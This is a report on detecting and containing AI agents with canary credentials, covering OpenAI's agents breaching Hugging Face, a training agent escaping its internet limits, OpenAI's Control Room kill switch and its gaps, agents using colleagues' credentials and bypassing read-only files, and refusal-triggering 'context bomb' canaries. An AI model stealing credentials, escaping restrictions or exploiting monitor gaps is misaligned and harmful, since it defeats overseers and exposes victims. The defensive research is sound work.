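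The response on 19 July was also slower than the agents. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had begun reading the company's stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the total at 956, including sensor credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. An automatic quarantine could have taken effect before the agents reached the secrets, but only if the alert identified the right sessions, and OpenAI didn't link the alert to the tests until later. The theft also shows why a response system's credentials should be stored where the agents can't reach them.

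During the cleanup, responders terminated six containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories used for messages.

For days, neither company realised that they were dealing with the same agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating the breach. If the companies had compared such details on 17 July, OpenAI might have found the stolen key before agents reused it.

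No public account says that a canary triggered either company's response. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests involving Artifactory's cloud roles, while Hugging Face's came from its analysis of security logs. Cox, who writes for the canary company Tracebit, argues that a unique canary in every container could have shown which ones the agents had entered. The agents tested credentials they found before sharing them, which gives this argument some support. But on 27 June, OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert, traced it to the tests and let the tests continue, and they might have done the same after a canary hit. OpenAI has since begun adding what it calls deception-based tripwires.

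### Halting a job's model output

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused model output for research runs that could execute code or use tools. In September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run failed to stop automatically, staff were unsure whether to stop it, and it continued for another two and a half hours.

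On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. Each job obtains a unique identifier from Control Room when it starts.
2. The job sends this identifier with every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, which runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a researcher has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

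A job's model output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. The delay comes from a cache of earlier authorisations, which lets the system handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. In the September case, a stop order issued as soon as the person began looking would have ended the output within 19 minutes of the start of the behaviour. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* presents the system as a response to that case, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not explicitly make the connection.

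OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write and frequently change the code of individual jobs, and a faulty job could otherwise bypass the order. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request, which is safer but stops all research jobs. A company whose agents handle urgent customer work would need a fallback before adopting the same rule.

Halting model output is only part of a quarantine. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's underlying process may keep running, so commands it has already started can continue and its credentials still need revoking. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used the kill switch or how many false alerts have stopped jobs.

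A company that uses hosted models could build something similar by routing all its agents' model requests through its own gateway and refusing those from a quarantined session. An agent that can reach another model could still get output from it, much as the September agent consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI limits that risk separately. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and that teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to break out.

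## Who should be alerted, and what must the alert contain?

Automatic containment can stop an agent before anyone has read the alert, but a person still has to work out why the agent used the canary. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a legitimate agent that lost its access after using a canary it found on a debugging page instead of the working key in its instructions. That agent needed clearer instructions, but if hostile text had misled it, staff would have had to remove the text.

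People also have to look for stolen credentials that the response missed. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a theft made possible by one missed credential. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware ran on the company's build machines on 11 May 2026, and staff replaced every credential they believed it had exposed but missed one. Less than three days later, an attacker was using that credential to copy all the company's repositories. The security team learned of the theft from a ransom demand on 16 May, took nine hours to confirm it, and needed another three and a half hours to suspend every GitHub application.

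Staff use what they find to decide whether to widen the containment or lift it. Some automated responses also set a deadline for that decision. Ghifiardi's system blocked a client for 15 minutes and then restored its access, which limits the disruption from a mistaken block. But if nobody responds to the alert within 15 minutes, a real intruder also regains access.

The last job is to warn outside parties, such as customers whose data the agent could read and companies whose credentials it held. Hugging Face reported its July 2026 intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. According to GitGuardian's *Catch secret theft on your developers' machines with a Kubeconfig honeytoken* (2026), a 40-minute compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, exposed secrets from 2,488 organisations, many of which nobody can notify. A defender can at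 least keep a list of security contacts for every service its agents use.

### What the alert needs

The on-call responder may never have heard of the agent, so the alert has to include a description of what happened and instructions for what to do next.

| Field | Use to the responder |
|---|---|
| Canary name and type | Indicates how deliberate the hit was |
| Where and when it was planted | Gives the place to start looking for the leak |
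| Agent, session and owner | Identifies the logs to read and the person to ask |
| Source address, time and action | Helps separate the agent's own request from an outsider's |
| What the response has cut | Prevents duplicate work |
| What failed | Lists the access that someone must cut by hand |
| How to reverse the response | Lets staff restore the agent without guesswork |

The defender has to put the location in the canary's record when creating the canary. Thinkst's canaries have a free-text reminder field for this, and Thinkst Canary's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken* warns against finding out during an incident that the reminder reads "test". Grafana Labs puts the owner, environment and location in this field.

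The source address is less dependable. Thinkst Canary's *Syslog Example Logs* notes that when someone looks up a fake domain name, the alert records the server that performed the lookup, not that person's machine. AWS sometimes reports only the name of one of its own services instead of an address. Thinkst Canary's *Alert Annotation AWS API Key Canarytoken No Source IP* advises treating the key as compromised even then. The alert should state that the address is unknown, because a responder could mistake a blank field for a fault in the alert.

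Here is a sample alert for an invented agent, about a minute after the response began:

```
CANARY HIT: agent contained, 1 credential still working

Canary     backup-17, a fake AWS key
Planted    1 Dec 13:20 UTC, "backup" profile in the AWS
           credentials file on build-42
Agent      invoice-agent, session run-4821
           Owner: Finance Tools team
Hit        13:54:40 UTC, GetCallerIdentity, from 203.0.113.24
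           Outside our network. First hit from this address.
Received   13:59:58 UTC
Done       14:00:02 paused build-42
           14:00:05 cut its network
           14:00:40 denied its AWS role, refusal confirmed
FAILED     GitHub token gh-invoice: 3 requests timed out
Do now     Revoke gh-invoice by hand (runbook 12)
To undo    Runbook 14, two approvers. Start a new session;
           do not resume run-4821.
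```

The outside address means someone has probably copied the session's credentials, so revoking the GitHub token is urgent even though the agent is paused.

The software can't yet fill in the lower half of this alert at 14:00:00, so it should page someone immediately with the first few fields, then update the same incident as each action finishes. The alert should name credentials without including their secret values, because many people and systems will receive it. Before storing or forwarding an alert, Ghifiardi's system likewise removed the password the intruder typed.

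### The Grafana Labs intrusion of April 2025

Grafana Labs makes monitoring software, much of it open source, and builds it with GitHub Actions, which runs scripts called workflows when something happens in a repository. Workflows often need credentials, which GitHub stores as "secrets" and supplies when a workflow runs. Anyone can copy a public repository and propose a change to it, and GitHub offers two triggers for running a workflow on such a proposal. `pull_request` withholds the secrets from an outsider's code, while `pull_request_target` gives the workflow access to them.

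On 25 April 2025, an employee's change switched one workflow to `pull_request_target`. The workflow also inserted the name of the contributor's branch into a script, so an outsider could put a command in the branch name and GitHub would run it. Andersson and Moore, in *Lessons from that security incident when everything went wrong*, give the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 17:52 | The vulnerable workflow goes live |
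| 26 April, 04:30 | The attacker starts taking secrets |
| 26 April, 06:15 | The attacker tests the stolen keys and sets off a canary |
| 26 April, 08:00 | Staff declare an incident |
| 26 April, 11:00 | Staff understand the extent of the intrusion |

Before the attack, a security researcher reported the flaw through the company's bug bounty programme, but staff didn't see the report in time. The attacker found the flaw with Gato-X, a tool that searches GitHub organisations for vulnerable workflows and tries to exploit them. The command in the branch name downloaded and ran a script that exposed the workflow's credentials.

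*Grafana GitHub Actions Security Incident* (Sharma, 2025) reconstructs the next step from public traces. The stolen credentials most likely belonged to grafana-delivery-bot, an automated account that an attacker also used in the 2026 theft. The attacker used this account to add a workflow that gathered all the secrets it could reach, encrypted them and saved them as a downloadable file. The attacker then deleted the branch. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), published two days after the attack, says that the attacker repeated it against four private repositories, but a later company post describes all five affected repositories as public.

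The attacker checked the stolen credentials with TruffleHog, a tool that finds credentials and can test whether they work. It sent GetCallerIdentity requests to AWS, and one of the keys was a canary. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explains that TruffleHog recognises Thinkst's free AWS canaries and skips the AWS request, but it did not recognise the paid version that the company used.

Grafana Labs had planted canaries at two levels. GitHub lets an organisation share one secret among many repositories or keep a secret in a single repository. The two levels give different information when a canary fires:

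| Canaries that fire | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Organisation-level only | At least one repository with access to the shared secret has leaked |
| One repository-level canary | That repository has leaked |
| Several repository-level canaries | The theft has spread, and logs must show where it began |

Grafana Labs says one notification revealed the exact entry point, which implies a repository-level canary fired. The canary could identify only the repository, and staff found the flaw by reviewing recent changes.

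People carried out the whole response. They removed the workflow, disabled workflows in all public repositories, replaced the exposed tokens and used TruffleHog to check that the old ones no longer worked. They also ran Gato-X on their own repositories to look for similar flaws. The company's post-incident review, also titled *Grafana security update* (2025), adds that staff paused all deployments and checked every commit. The pause delayed the public announcement because the company publishes its website through the same automated system. The investigation closed on 12 May and found no changed code, no access to production systems and no exposed customer data.

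Grafana Labs describes the intrusion as contained "within minutes", but that can hardly include the hour and 45 minutes between the canary hit and staff declaring an incident. The attacker had already held the secrets for another hour and 45 minutes before testing them. Grafana Labs believes the attacker was collecting tokens for later use, so the good outcome was due partly to the canary and partly to the attacker waiting to use them.

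### Paging and escalation

The alert came on a Saturday morning. According to the post-incident review, engineers in other time zones responded almost immediately, but Moore says two members of the security team "just happened to notice" it. A chat message works only if someone happens to see it, while a paging service rings the phone of the person on call and records whether they have acknowledged the alert.

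By August 2025, Grafana Labs was sending canary alerts to Slack and to an escalation chain running from on-call security staff to security managers. When an agent triggers the alert, a reasonable schedule is to page the first responder immediately, a second after five minutes and a manager after ten. Acknowledging the page should stop the escalation without closing the incident. If the responder then does nothing for 15 minutes, the paging service should page again, because people sometimes acknowledge alerts and fall back asleep.

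A fixed rule should determine which hits page someone. A hit on a canary AWS key should always page, regardless of the score a sorting program gives it, because such a program can fail to escalate a real intrusion, as Hugging Face's did. Hits on noisier canaries, such as fake web addresses, can go to a chat channel or a ticket unless they come from an agent's machine.

The agent's owner should receive the alert too. The owner usually knows what task the agent was doing and can often explain an odd request faster than the security team can work out the reason for it. But the owner shouldn't be able to cancel the security team's alert, since an owner who wants the agent running again has a reason to call the credential's use harmless.

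### Grouping that does not hide a second intruder

Poorly configured alert grouping can hide a new thief. PagerDuty, a paging tool, can add every later alert on a service to the first incident until someone resolves it, according to its *Time-Based Alert Grouping*. With that setting, new alerts could have been added to the Grafana Labs incident for 16 days.

The canary service may group alerts as well. Thinkst Canary's *What is the life cycle of an incident* says that it combines events only if they come from the same address, involve the same service and occur close together. But Grafana Labs advises acknowledging Thinkst alerts early, because later hits from different addresses may otherwise be added to the first alert without a notification. The Thinkst page describes decoy machines, and Thinkst's fake keys may work differently. A defender can check by using one canary from two addresses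 and counting the alerts.

GitGuardian's canaries alert when their status changes from active to triggered, so a second thief who tries the same key before staff reset it may not cause a new alert. According to GitGuardian's *Understand honeytoken events and trigger mechanism*, the service also stops recording events once a canary has 100 open ones. A burst at 34 calls per second, like those in hrbrmstr's honeypots, would reach that limit in about three seconds, and any later thief would not appear in the event list either.

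The response software should page again when a hit involves a new IP address, a new canary or a new session, and add other repeat hits to the open incident. Attackers can rent many addresses and trigger a page with each one, so after the first few pages the software can send a summary every ten minutes instead.

Staff should also plant a fresh canary in the same place soon after a hit. Grafana Labs recommends doing this while keeping the old one for investigation, because a thief might reuse or sell it. A later hit on the old canary may come from anyone who has obtained the stolen copy, but a hit on the new one means that someone has read that location since the first response.

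### A channel the agent cannot reach

Many companies give agents access to email and chat. If the security team posts alerts in a channel that such an agent can read, the agent may learn which canary it touched and which of its credentials still work. An agent that can edit or delete messages could remove the alert. Pausing the suspect session doesn't solve this, because other sessions may have the same task, memory or hostile instructions.

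The response software should send alerts from an account that no agent can use, to a paging service and a private channel that no agent identity can open. Staff should also discuss the incident in that channel, and check which automated assistants are members of it.

The channel must also reject forged alerts. In Ghifiardi's system, a small program accepted alerts only from the canary server's address and attached a code computed from the message and a shared secret. The gateway that enforced the block recomputed the code before acting. It also rejected messages more than 30 seconds old and messages it had already received, so an intruder could not record a real alert and send it again.

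Ghifiardi also ran a monitoring dashboard that received copies of the gateway's events, but treated the gateway's own log as the authoritative record. This was sensible because the study found that a specially written web path could make the dashboard forward requests to other internal machines. Grafana Labs kept copies of its GitHub logs in its own log system. An attacker with the right permissions can delete logs from GitHub.

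An intruder may also try to turn off the alerts. Thinkst's service raises an alert when someone changes its console or notification settings. That alert should go through a second channel, because the change may have disabled the usual one.

### Testing the alert path

A broken canary looks the same as one that nobody has touched. Help Net Security's *Product showcase*, written to promote GitGuardian's canaries, argues that a decoy that disappears unnoticed is worse than none, because the team believes it is covered. This applies to any vendor's canaries and to the systems that monitor them.

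| Fault | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Someone deleted the canary | Compare the inventory with what is on each machine |
| The canary key no longer works | Use a sample of keys on a schedule |
| AWS did not log the use | Check separately when each key was last used |
| The monitor has stopped | Have it send a regular signal to another system, which pages staff if the signal stops |
| Alerts go to the wrong person | Send an unannounced test page |

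GitGuardian's software addresses the first fault by listing machines without a canary and replacing deleted canaries the next time it runs. Thinkst Canary addresses the third with a separate check, several times a day, for keys that someone used without leaving a normal log entry. This check can't supply a source address and may run hours after the key is used, so it is a backup and too slow to start containment.

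Many services can send a dummy alert, which tests only whether alerts are delivered. Google Cloud's *Collect GitGuardian Enterprise logs* recommends sending a test message, confirming that it arrived and checking when the receiving system last received data. These checks can all pass even if the canary is missing or the monitor can't read AWS's logs.

In a full rehearsal, staff start a test agent with harmless credentials and a real canary, use the canary from another machine, and record when each stage finishes, from the first alert to the confirmed loss of access. In some rehearsals, the first responder should ignore the page to check that the second responder is paged. In others, staff should block one revocation request and check whether the alert shows the failure. Finally, staff should restore the agent using only the instructions in the alert.

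AWS alerts can take up to 30 minutes, so a test shouldn't count as failed before then. If tests run every T hours and each allows half an hour for the alert, a fault that begins at a random time goes unnoticed for an average of

T / 2 + 0.5 hours.

That is 12.5 hours with daily tests and about three and a half days with weekly ones. The monitor's regular signal can reveal an outage within minutes, but it doesn't test the canaries.

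The test machine should not be on an allow-list, a list of addresses whose hits don't raise alerts. GitGuardian's service records hits from allowed addresses, but they don't trigger the canary. A rehearsal from such a machine would not test the alert, and an intruder who took over the machine could try every canary without raising one.

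## How did automatic revocation perform against language-model agents?

Ghifiardi built a small records service with invented data, let AI agents attack it, and revoked the access of any agent that used a canary credential. An agent needed a valid key to export the records. The service had one deliberate weakness, a debugging page that showed the real key to anyone who opened it. The agents could send web requests to the service and use any credential they found, but they couldn't run code on it or reach the internet.

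The agents used two small models, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, that ran on the researcher's own computer. Both are far weaker than the models in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

### Decoys beside a real leak

Ghifiardi first placed the decoys next to the real leak. One was a backup file containing a canary key. Another was a supposedly outdated internal interface, which the site's index files mentioned. In a second version of the defence, this interface offered an endless series of pages to waste the agent's time. The service would end the session if the agent used the canary key or made 12 requests for decoys.

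The larger of the two models attacked each version once and succeeded both times. It read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records in six requests and about a minute, without opening a decoy. In a third session, with no decoys, it found the key but tried the wrong export addresses until its three minutes ran out. The agent therefore did better against the defended service than the undefended one, which shows that single sessions establish little. The two successful sessions also started from the same random seed and used the same number of requests and amount of text, so they probably followed the same path and provide little more evidence than one session would.

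Still, the sessions show that an agent with a working route to its goal may have no reason to explore. Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, found much the same with stronger models. They paired eight hacking agents with two models each and gave every pair three attempts per condition at a web application with a real flaw. The agents exploited the flaw in 46 of 48 attempts with no defence, 44 of 48 with a separate, fixed decoy, and 38 of 48 when the decoy adapted its answers to the agent's behaviour.

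Other evidence suggests that agents often attack decoys but attack the real target as well. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton in which 21 models read file listings, web traffic and similar material and marked what they would attack. The models chose the planted traps 78.5% of the time, often after identifying them as traps in their reasoning, compared with 37% for human professionals in an earlier study. But adding traps did not measurably reduce how often the models chose the real weaknesses. Marking a line had no consequences for the models, so the 78.5% may overstate how often an agent with a working key would go after a decoy.

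### Closing the leak or baiting it

Ghifiardi then put the canary on the debugging page in place of the real key. A gateway in front of the service checked every request. If a client used the canary, the gateway refused all of that client's requests for 15 minutes, even those with a valid key.

The smaller model ran 60 sessions against three versions of the service:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the gateway revoked its access |
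|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Each session allowed eight requests and 90 seconds. The agent's instructions included where to look and the export address, so the study tested whether the agent would exploit a known weakness, not whether it could find one. Ghifiardi finalized the protocol before the first session.

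The sessions came in sets of three, one for each version, with the same task and random seed. This allowed a paired comparison, the exact McNemar test, which counts only the sets in which two versions had different outcomes. In all 20 sets, the agent stole the records from the leaking service and failed against the one with the canary. If the defence had made no difference, each of these disagreements would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of all 20 going the same way, in either direction, is

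p = 2 × (1/2)^20 ≈ 0.0000019.

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. There were no disagreements between the closed page and the canary page (p = 1), so that comparison provides no evidence that the canary prevented any thefts.

This design was unlikely to show any benefit from the canary, because closing the leak had already reduced thefts to zero. The version with the canary also left no working key within the agent's reach, so the export would have failed whether or not the gateway revoked anything. To measure how much theft revocation prevents, an experiment would need a second weakness that the agent could exploit after touching the canary. The sample was also small. With no thefts in twenty sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the true theft rate extends up to 16.1%.

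The canary improved detection. When the page was closed, the agent got a "not found" error and the defender had no clear sign of an attack. With the canary, the gateway identified and blocked the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the page but sent a key that the gateway did not recognise. The small model may have miscopied the canary, and a gateway looking for an exact match would miss the altered key.

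### From alert to refusal in 303 milliseconds

Ghifiardi tested the response on its own by replacing the agents with a script and running the system on a Google Cloud virtual server. The alert came from OpenCanary, a free honeypot program set up to offer a fake login. The script gave the simulated attacker a valid key to the records, so that only detection could end its access.

The attacker exported the records and then tried the fake login. The gateway revoked the attacker's access 13 milliseconds after OpenCanary logged the attempt, and refused its next export 76 milliseconds after that. The refusal came within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, including the script's own delays. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests after the revocation.

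These are two measurements on an almost idle system, and the layout made the response fast. The honeypot and the gateway ran on the same server, and the gateway enforced the block itself, so there was no wait for a cloud provider to deliver a log or propagate a permission change. Those two steps caused most of the delay in the earlier comparison of AWS canaries. A company could get similar speed for services behind its own gateway, but not for an agent's direct access to AWS.

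The gateway acted only on alerts that passed the signature, age and repeat checks described earlier. The signature covers the whole message, so an intruder who changed the client's name in a real alert would invalidate the signature.

Refusing repeated alerts keeps an intruder from reusing an old one to renew a block that staff have lifted. Because alerts expire after 30 seconds, the gateway needs to store each one only briefly, but the time limit requires accurate clocks. If the signing program's clock ran a minute slow, the gateway would reject every genuine alert as too old.

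The script attacked several of these checks by sending a forged alert from the attacker's machine, an alert with a wrong signature and a second copy of a valid alert. The system rejected all three. After the revocation, the attacker also claimed to be forwarding requests for another address, but the gateway ignored the claim and kept the block in place.

The gateway kept its list of blocked clients only in memory, so restarting it would restore an attacker's access. It also identified clients by the address they connected from. Many agents in a company may share one address, so blocking it would cut them all off. An attacker who moved to a new address would appear as a new client.

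### Several agents at once

Ghifiardi next ran groups of attacking agents on the service at the same time as one legitimate agent. Every agent's requests carried a signed identity, so the gateway could always distinguish the agents. Many real deployments can't do this because several sessions share one agent identity.

| Run | Attackers revoked | Legitimate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, no model | 4 | Exported records before and after the revocations |
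| 4-billion-parameter model | 4 of 5 | Used the canary and lost its access |
| 9.7-billion-parameter model, three-minute limit | 0 of 5 | Ran out of time |
| 9.7-billion-parameter model, longer limit | 3 of 5 | Saw the canary but did not use it; never exported |

No attacker exported real records in any run, but the defence was only partly responsible. In the three-minute run, six agents shared one computer and averaged about five model turns each. In the longer run, all 90 export requests went to an address that did not exist, and the test software's own filter blocked 19 of one agent's 40 calls.

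In the longer run, the three captured agents lost their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the page served them the canary. These times mostly reflect how long the agents took to use the canary rather than how fast the gateway responded, because it revoked each agent's access as soon as the agent used the canary. An agent that had also picked up a real key could have used it during that time.

After losing access, the three agents sent another 58 requests, including retries of the canary minutes later. The gateway refused them all, while the other agents kept their access. This is the best evidence in the study that revocation can stop one agent without affecting the others, although it comes from a single run.

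### The legitimate agent that took the bait

The legitimate agent in the second run is the one mentioned earlier that used the canary even though its instructions contained a working key. Ghifiardi concludes that defenders should treat canary use as a strong signal but not proof, and should favour narrow, reversible responses such as the 15-minute block.

Ghifiardi records no completed export by the legitimate agent in any of the three runs that used a model. The evidence that harmless clients can keep working during a revocation therefore comes from scripts, which do not search for a better key.

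Stronger models also use credentials that aren't theirs, but rarely. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions, using another model to play the user and write the results of the agent's commands. In each continuation, GitHub rejected the agent's own login, and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Three recent models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. In one session, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that switching accounts might be risky but still switched.

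These rates are hard to apply to canaries. In some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential, so the rate among agents that saw it was probably higher. But the rejected login gave these agents a motive that was absent for Ghifiardi's legitimate agent, whose own key worked.

Clear instructions may prevent some of these mistakes. In a related test by Lim and Neo, the models got around the protection on a read-only file in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After the researchers added a project rule against this, two of the models never did it, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. The researchers did not test a similar rule for credentials.

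Tracebit's software instead steers a customer's approved agents away from canaries, according to the company's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026). This should reduce accidental hits, but it may also weaken detection, because an approved agent taken over by hostile text may keep avoiding the canaries.

### Diverting the attacker instead

A defender can also respond to a hit by sending the attacker to a copy of the service. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, using web applications whose real, known flaws they left open. Before each attack, a model read the application's source code, planned decoys and fake credentials, and listed the places an attacker would probably try. If a client used a fake credential, opened a decoy or attacked one of the listed places, a router sent all the client's later requests to an isolated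 copy with its own false secret.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 ARTEX tasks had no valid run with diversion, but Roh and colleagues recorded no runs that compromised the real application.

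Unlike Ghifiardi's experiment, this one included a weakness that the agent could still exploit after setting off the alarm. ARTEX exploited it on the copy in 14 of the first 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in 20 to 27 seconds. Attacks on the listed places triggered the router most often, and decoys less often, so the results support fast automatic containment more than canary credentials in particular. Roh and colleagues did not test simply blocking the attacker at the same moment, which might have worked equally well.

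A diverted attacker receives no refusal and may not notice the response. Across two versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. However, diverting a legitimate agent by mistake could do more harm than revoking its access, because the agent would get no error and might spend a day updating customer records in a copy that nobody uses. The router in this study never sent a diverted client back to the real application. It never diverted a harmless program that followed links on the site, but that program did not log in, search or upload anything.

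As in Ghifiardi's runs with several agents, the attacker was easy to tell apart from everyone else. It had its own entry point to the application, so the router never had to sort requests by sender.

### Canaries that trigger a model's refusal

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a canary meant to make the attacking model stop by itself. The canary contains a short text on a subject that the model's safety training or its provider's filters block. When an agent reads the text, the model may refuse to continue, or the provider may end the run. Texts on dangerous biology worked best against the American models, and texts on subjects politically sensitive in China worked best against the Chinese ones. Reading the canary also raises an alert before the agent tries to use anything.

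Tracebit tested five models in an AWS account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Each agent started with a key that had few permissions and was told to explore fully and do as much as it could without destroying anything. Tracebit scored 152 runs, some with no canary in the account and the rest with one.

| Result | Clean account | With the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
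| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the canary and in none with it. Kimi K2.6 still completed an attack path in 22% of runs with the canary, down from 80% without it. No run completed an attack path without raising an alert.

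Tracebit sells these canaries and ran the test itself. It told the agents to explore fully, which made them more likely to find the canary than an agent with a narrow goal, as Ghifiardi's first sessions suggest. The clean account also had no ordinary canaries, so the test could not separate the effect of the text from that of a decoy. Tracebit's later *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Its comparison runs included ordinary canaries with no response attached, and the agents reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs. An ordinary canary seems to stop very few agents by itself, and most of the earlier effect probably came from the text.

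The test did not include models stripped of their safeguards. Thinkst, a competitor that has released canaries with similar triggers, doubts that they are a long-term solution, because real attackers will almost certainly use models without safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* makes the same objection and predicts that the problem will grow as more people run models locally. Revocation works regardless of the attacker's model. Its effect also lasts, whereas an attacker whose model refuses still has the stolen keys and can start again with another. Tracebit itself advises customers to investigate and contain the intruder after a refusal.

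The text can also stop the defender's own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect only models the company does not use, but those texts would not stop attackers who use the same models as the company.

### How much time the canaries gave

Tracebit also measured how long attacking agents take to do damage after touching a canary, in a benchmark of 951 runs. Of the agents that gained administrator access, 95.9% had touched a canary before their first critical action. The median agent touched one in under two minutes. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that the top models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that the canaries gave the defender a head start of about eight minutes.

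An average of eight minutes would have left enough time for the automatic response to an AWS canary, which took 5 minutes 36 seconds in the earlier comparison. A person would have been too late, taking 10 minutes 40 seconds even with the faster canary. But many attacks were faster than the average. In the later experiment, agents reached an objective within five minutes of starting in 41 of the 71 runs with ordinary canaries.

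That experiment also tested nine traps designed mainly to mislead agents or waste their time. They included a false security report that labelled the real targets as canaries, a slow recovery service, and encrypted files that took a long time to crack. Tracebit left out runs in which the model refused, so these results do not depend on safety training in the same way. With all nine traps, none of the 70 runs reached an objective in the first five minutes, and 13 reached one within the two-hour limit. OpenAI's Astra model produced eight of those 13 in its ten runs. Against an agent like Astra, the traps mainly give the defender more time to revoke its access.

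## When should the response act before a person has looked?

Waiting for a person to look gives an intruder several more minutes of access, but responding automatically will sometimes lock out an agent that has done nothing wrong. The better choice depends on how often use of a canary credential means a real compromise and on how much harm each mistake does.

### The case for full automation

Tracebit's *How do I respond to an AI-driven attack* (2026) argues that the slowest part of the response is now the person who reads the alert, checks the context and chooses an action. Tracebit proposes that the alert automatically revoke the session's token or disable the account. People would still decide what should happen, but they would do so once, in advance, and investigate after containment.

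AWS lists purely manual quarantine among common mistakes, because an agent may run for hours before someone acts. Fast attacks also come from more than one tool. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that GitGuardian has catalogued about 45 agent-based attack frameworks, including variants. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines canaries with hooks into the model as it runs, to detect and stop agents that exceed their task or escape their isolated environment.

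Human review can also be wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue after looking at an alert about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face.

GitGuardian recommends automatically ending the session or revoking its credentials when a canary on a critical system raises an alert. The advice covers only the harm an intruder could do, which is greatest on a critical system. A mistaken lock-out also does the most harm there. If the agent approves card payments, for example, locking it out stops the payments.

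### The case for human review

In April 2025, false alerts locked people out of their accounts at many organisations. The incident shows how an automatic response can go wrong, although the alerts did not come from canaries. According to Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), the company found that its internal logs were storing some users' refresh tokens by mistake. When it invalidated those tokens, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. The author's account was blocked until he reset his password. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes one administrator with about half a dozen blocked accounts.

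A person might have become suspicious when so many alerts arrived together. The same thing could happen with canaries. If a faulty installation script put a canary where agents expect their real key, every agent would use it on its next run, and a fully automatic response would contain them all.

Some malware is set to do damage when a credential is revoked, which is another reason for caution. Infinum points out that reacting faster to such malware makes the damage worse. Akamai adds that the full code of the Mini Shai-Hulud worm became public on 12 May 2026, so other attackers can copy the technique.

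However, this is an argument against revoking first, and people make that mistake too. Marinho describes immediate revocation as muscle memory among responders. Software that always pauses the machine before revoking anything is less likely to get the order wrong than someone who has just been woken by an alert.

### Do canaries have almost no false alarms?

Tracebit argues for automation on the grounds that canaries have "almost no false-positive rate". A promotional article in Help Net Security makes a similar claim about GitGuardian's canaries, because normal engineering work gives nobody a reason to touch them. But people and programs also touch things without a good reason, which can cause false positives.

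Before Grafana Labs had announced its canaries, a few employees set them off by looking around. Security staff asked the employees why they had used the credentials, then closed the alerts. The company advises telling staff about canaries to reduce these accidents, but notes that this may also warn an attacker.

Microsoft's Defender for Identity has had a larger problem with false alarms. It monitors the directories where companies keep their user accounts, and customers can label fake accounts as honeytokens. In *Honeytoken alerts FP*, DefenderAdmin (2022) complained of a sudden run of alerts that had previously appeared only during planned security tests. Another customer later listed 475 alerts for looking up a decoy account and 20 for trying to log in with one in the same forum thread.

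The software company Liongard reports that its inventory tool can cause false positives, because it can list every account in a directory, including the decoys, and the security software cannot distinguish this from an intruder's search. Microsoft (2024) withdrew one of the lookup alerts. Microsoft (2025) then listed the login alert among the detections it was changing to reduce false positives, so alerts on actual use had produced them too.

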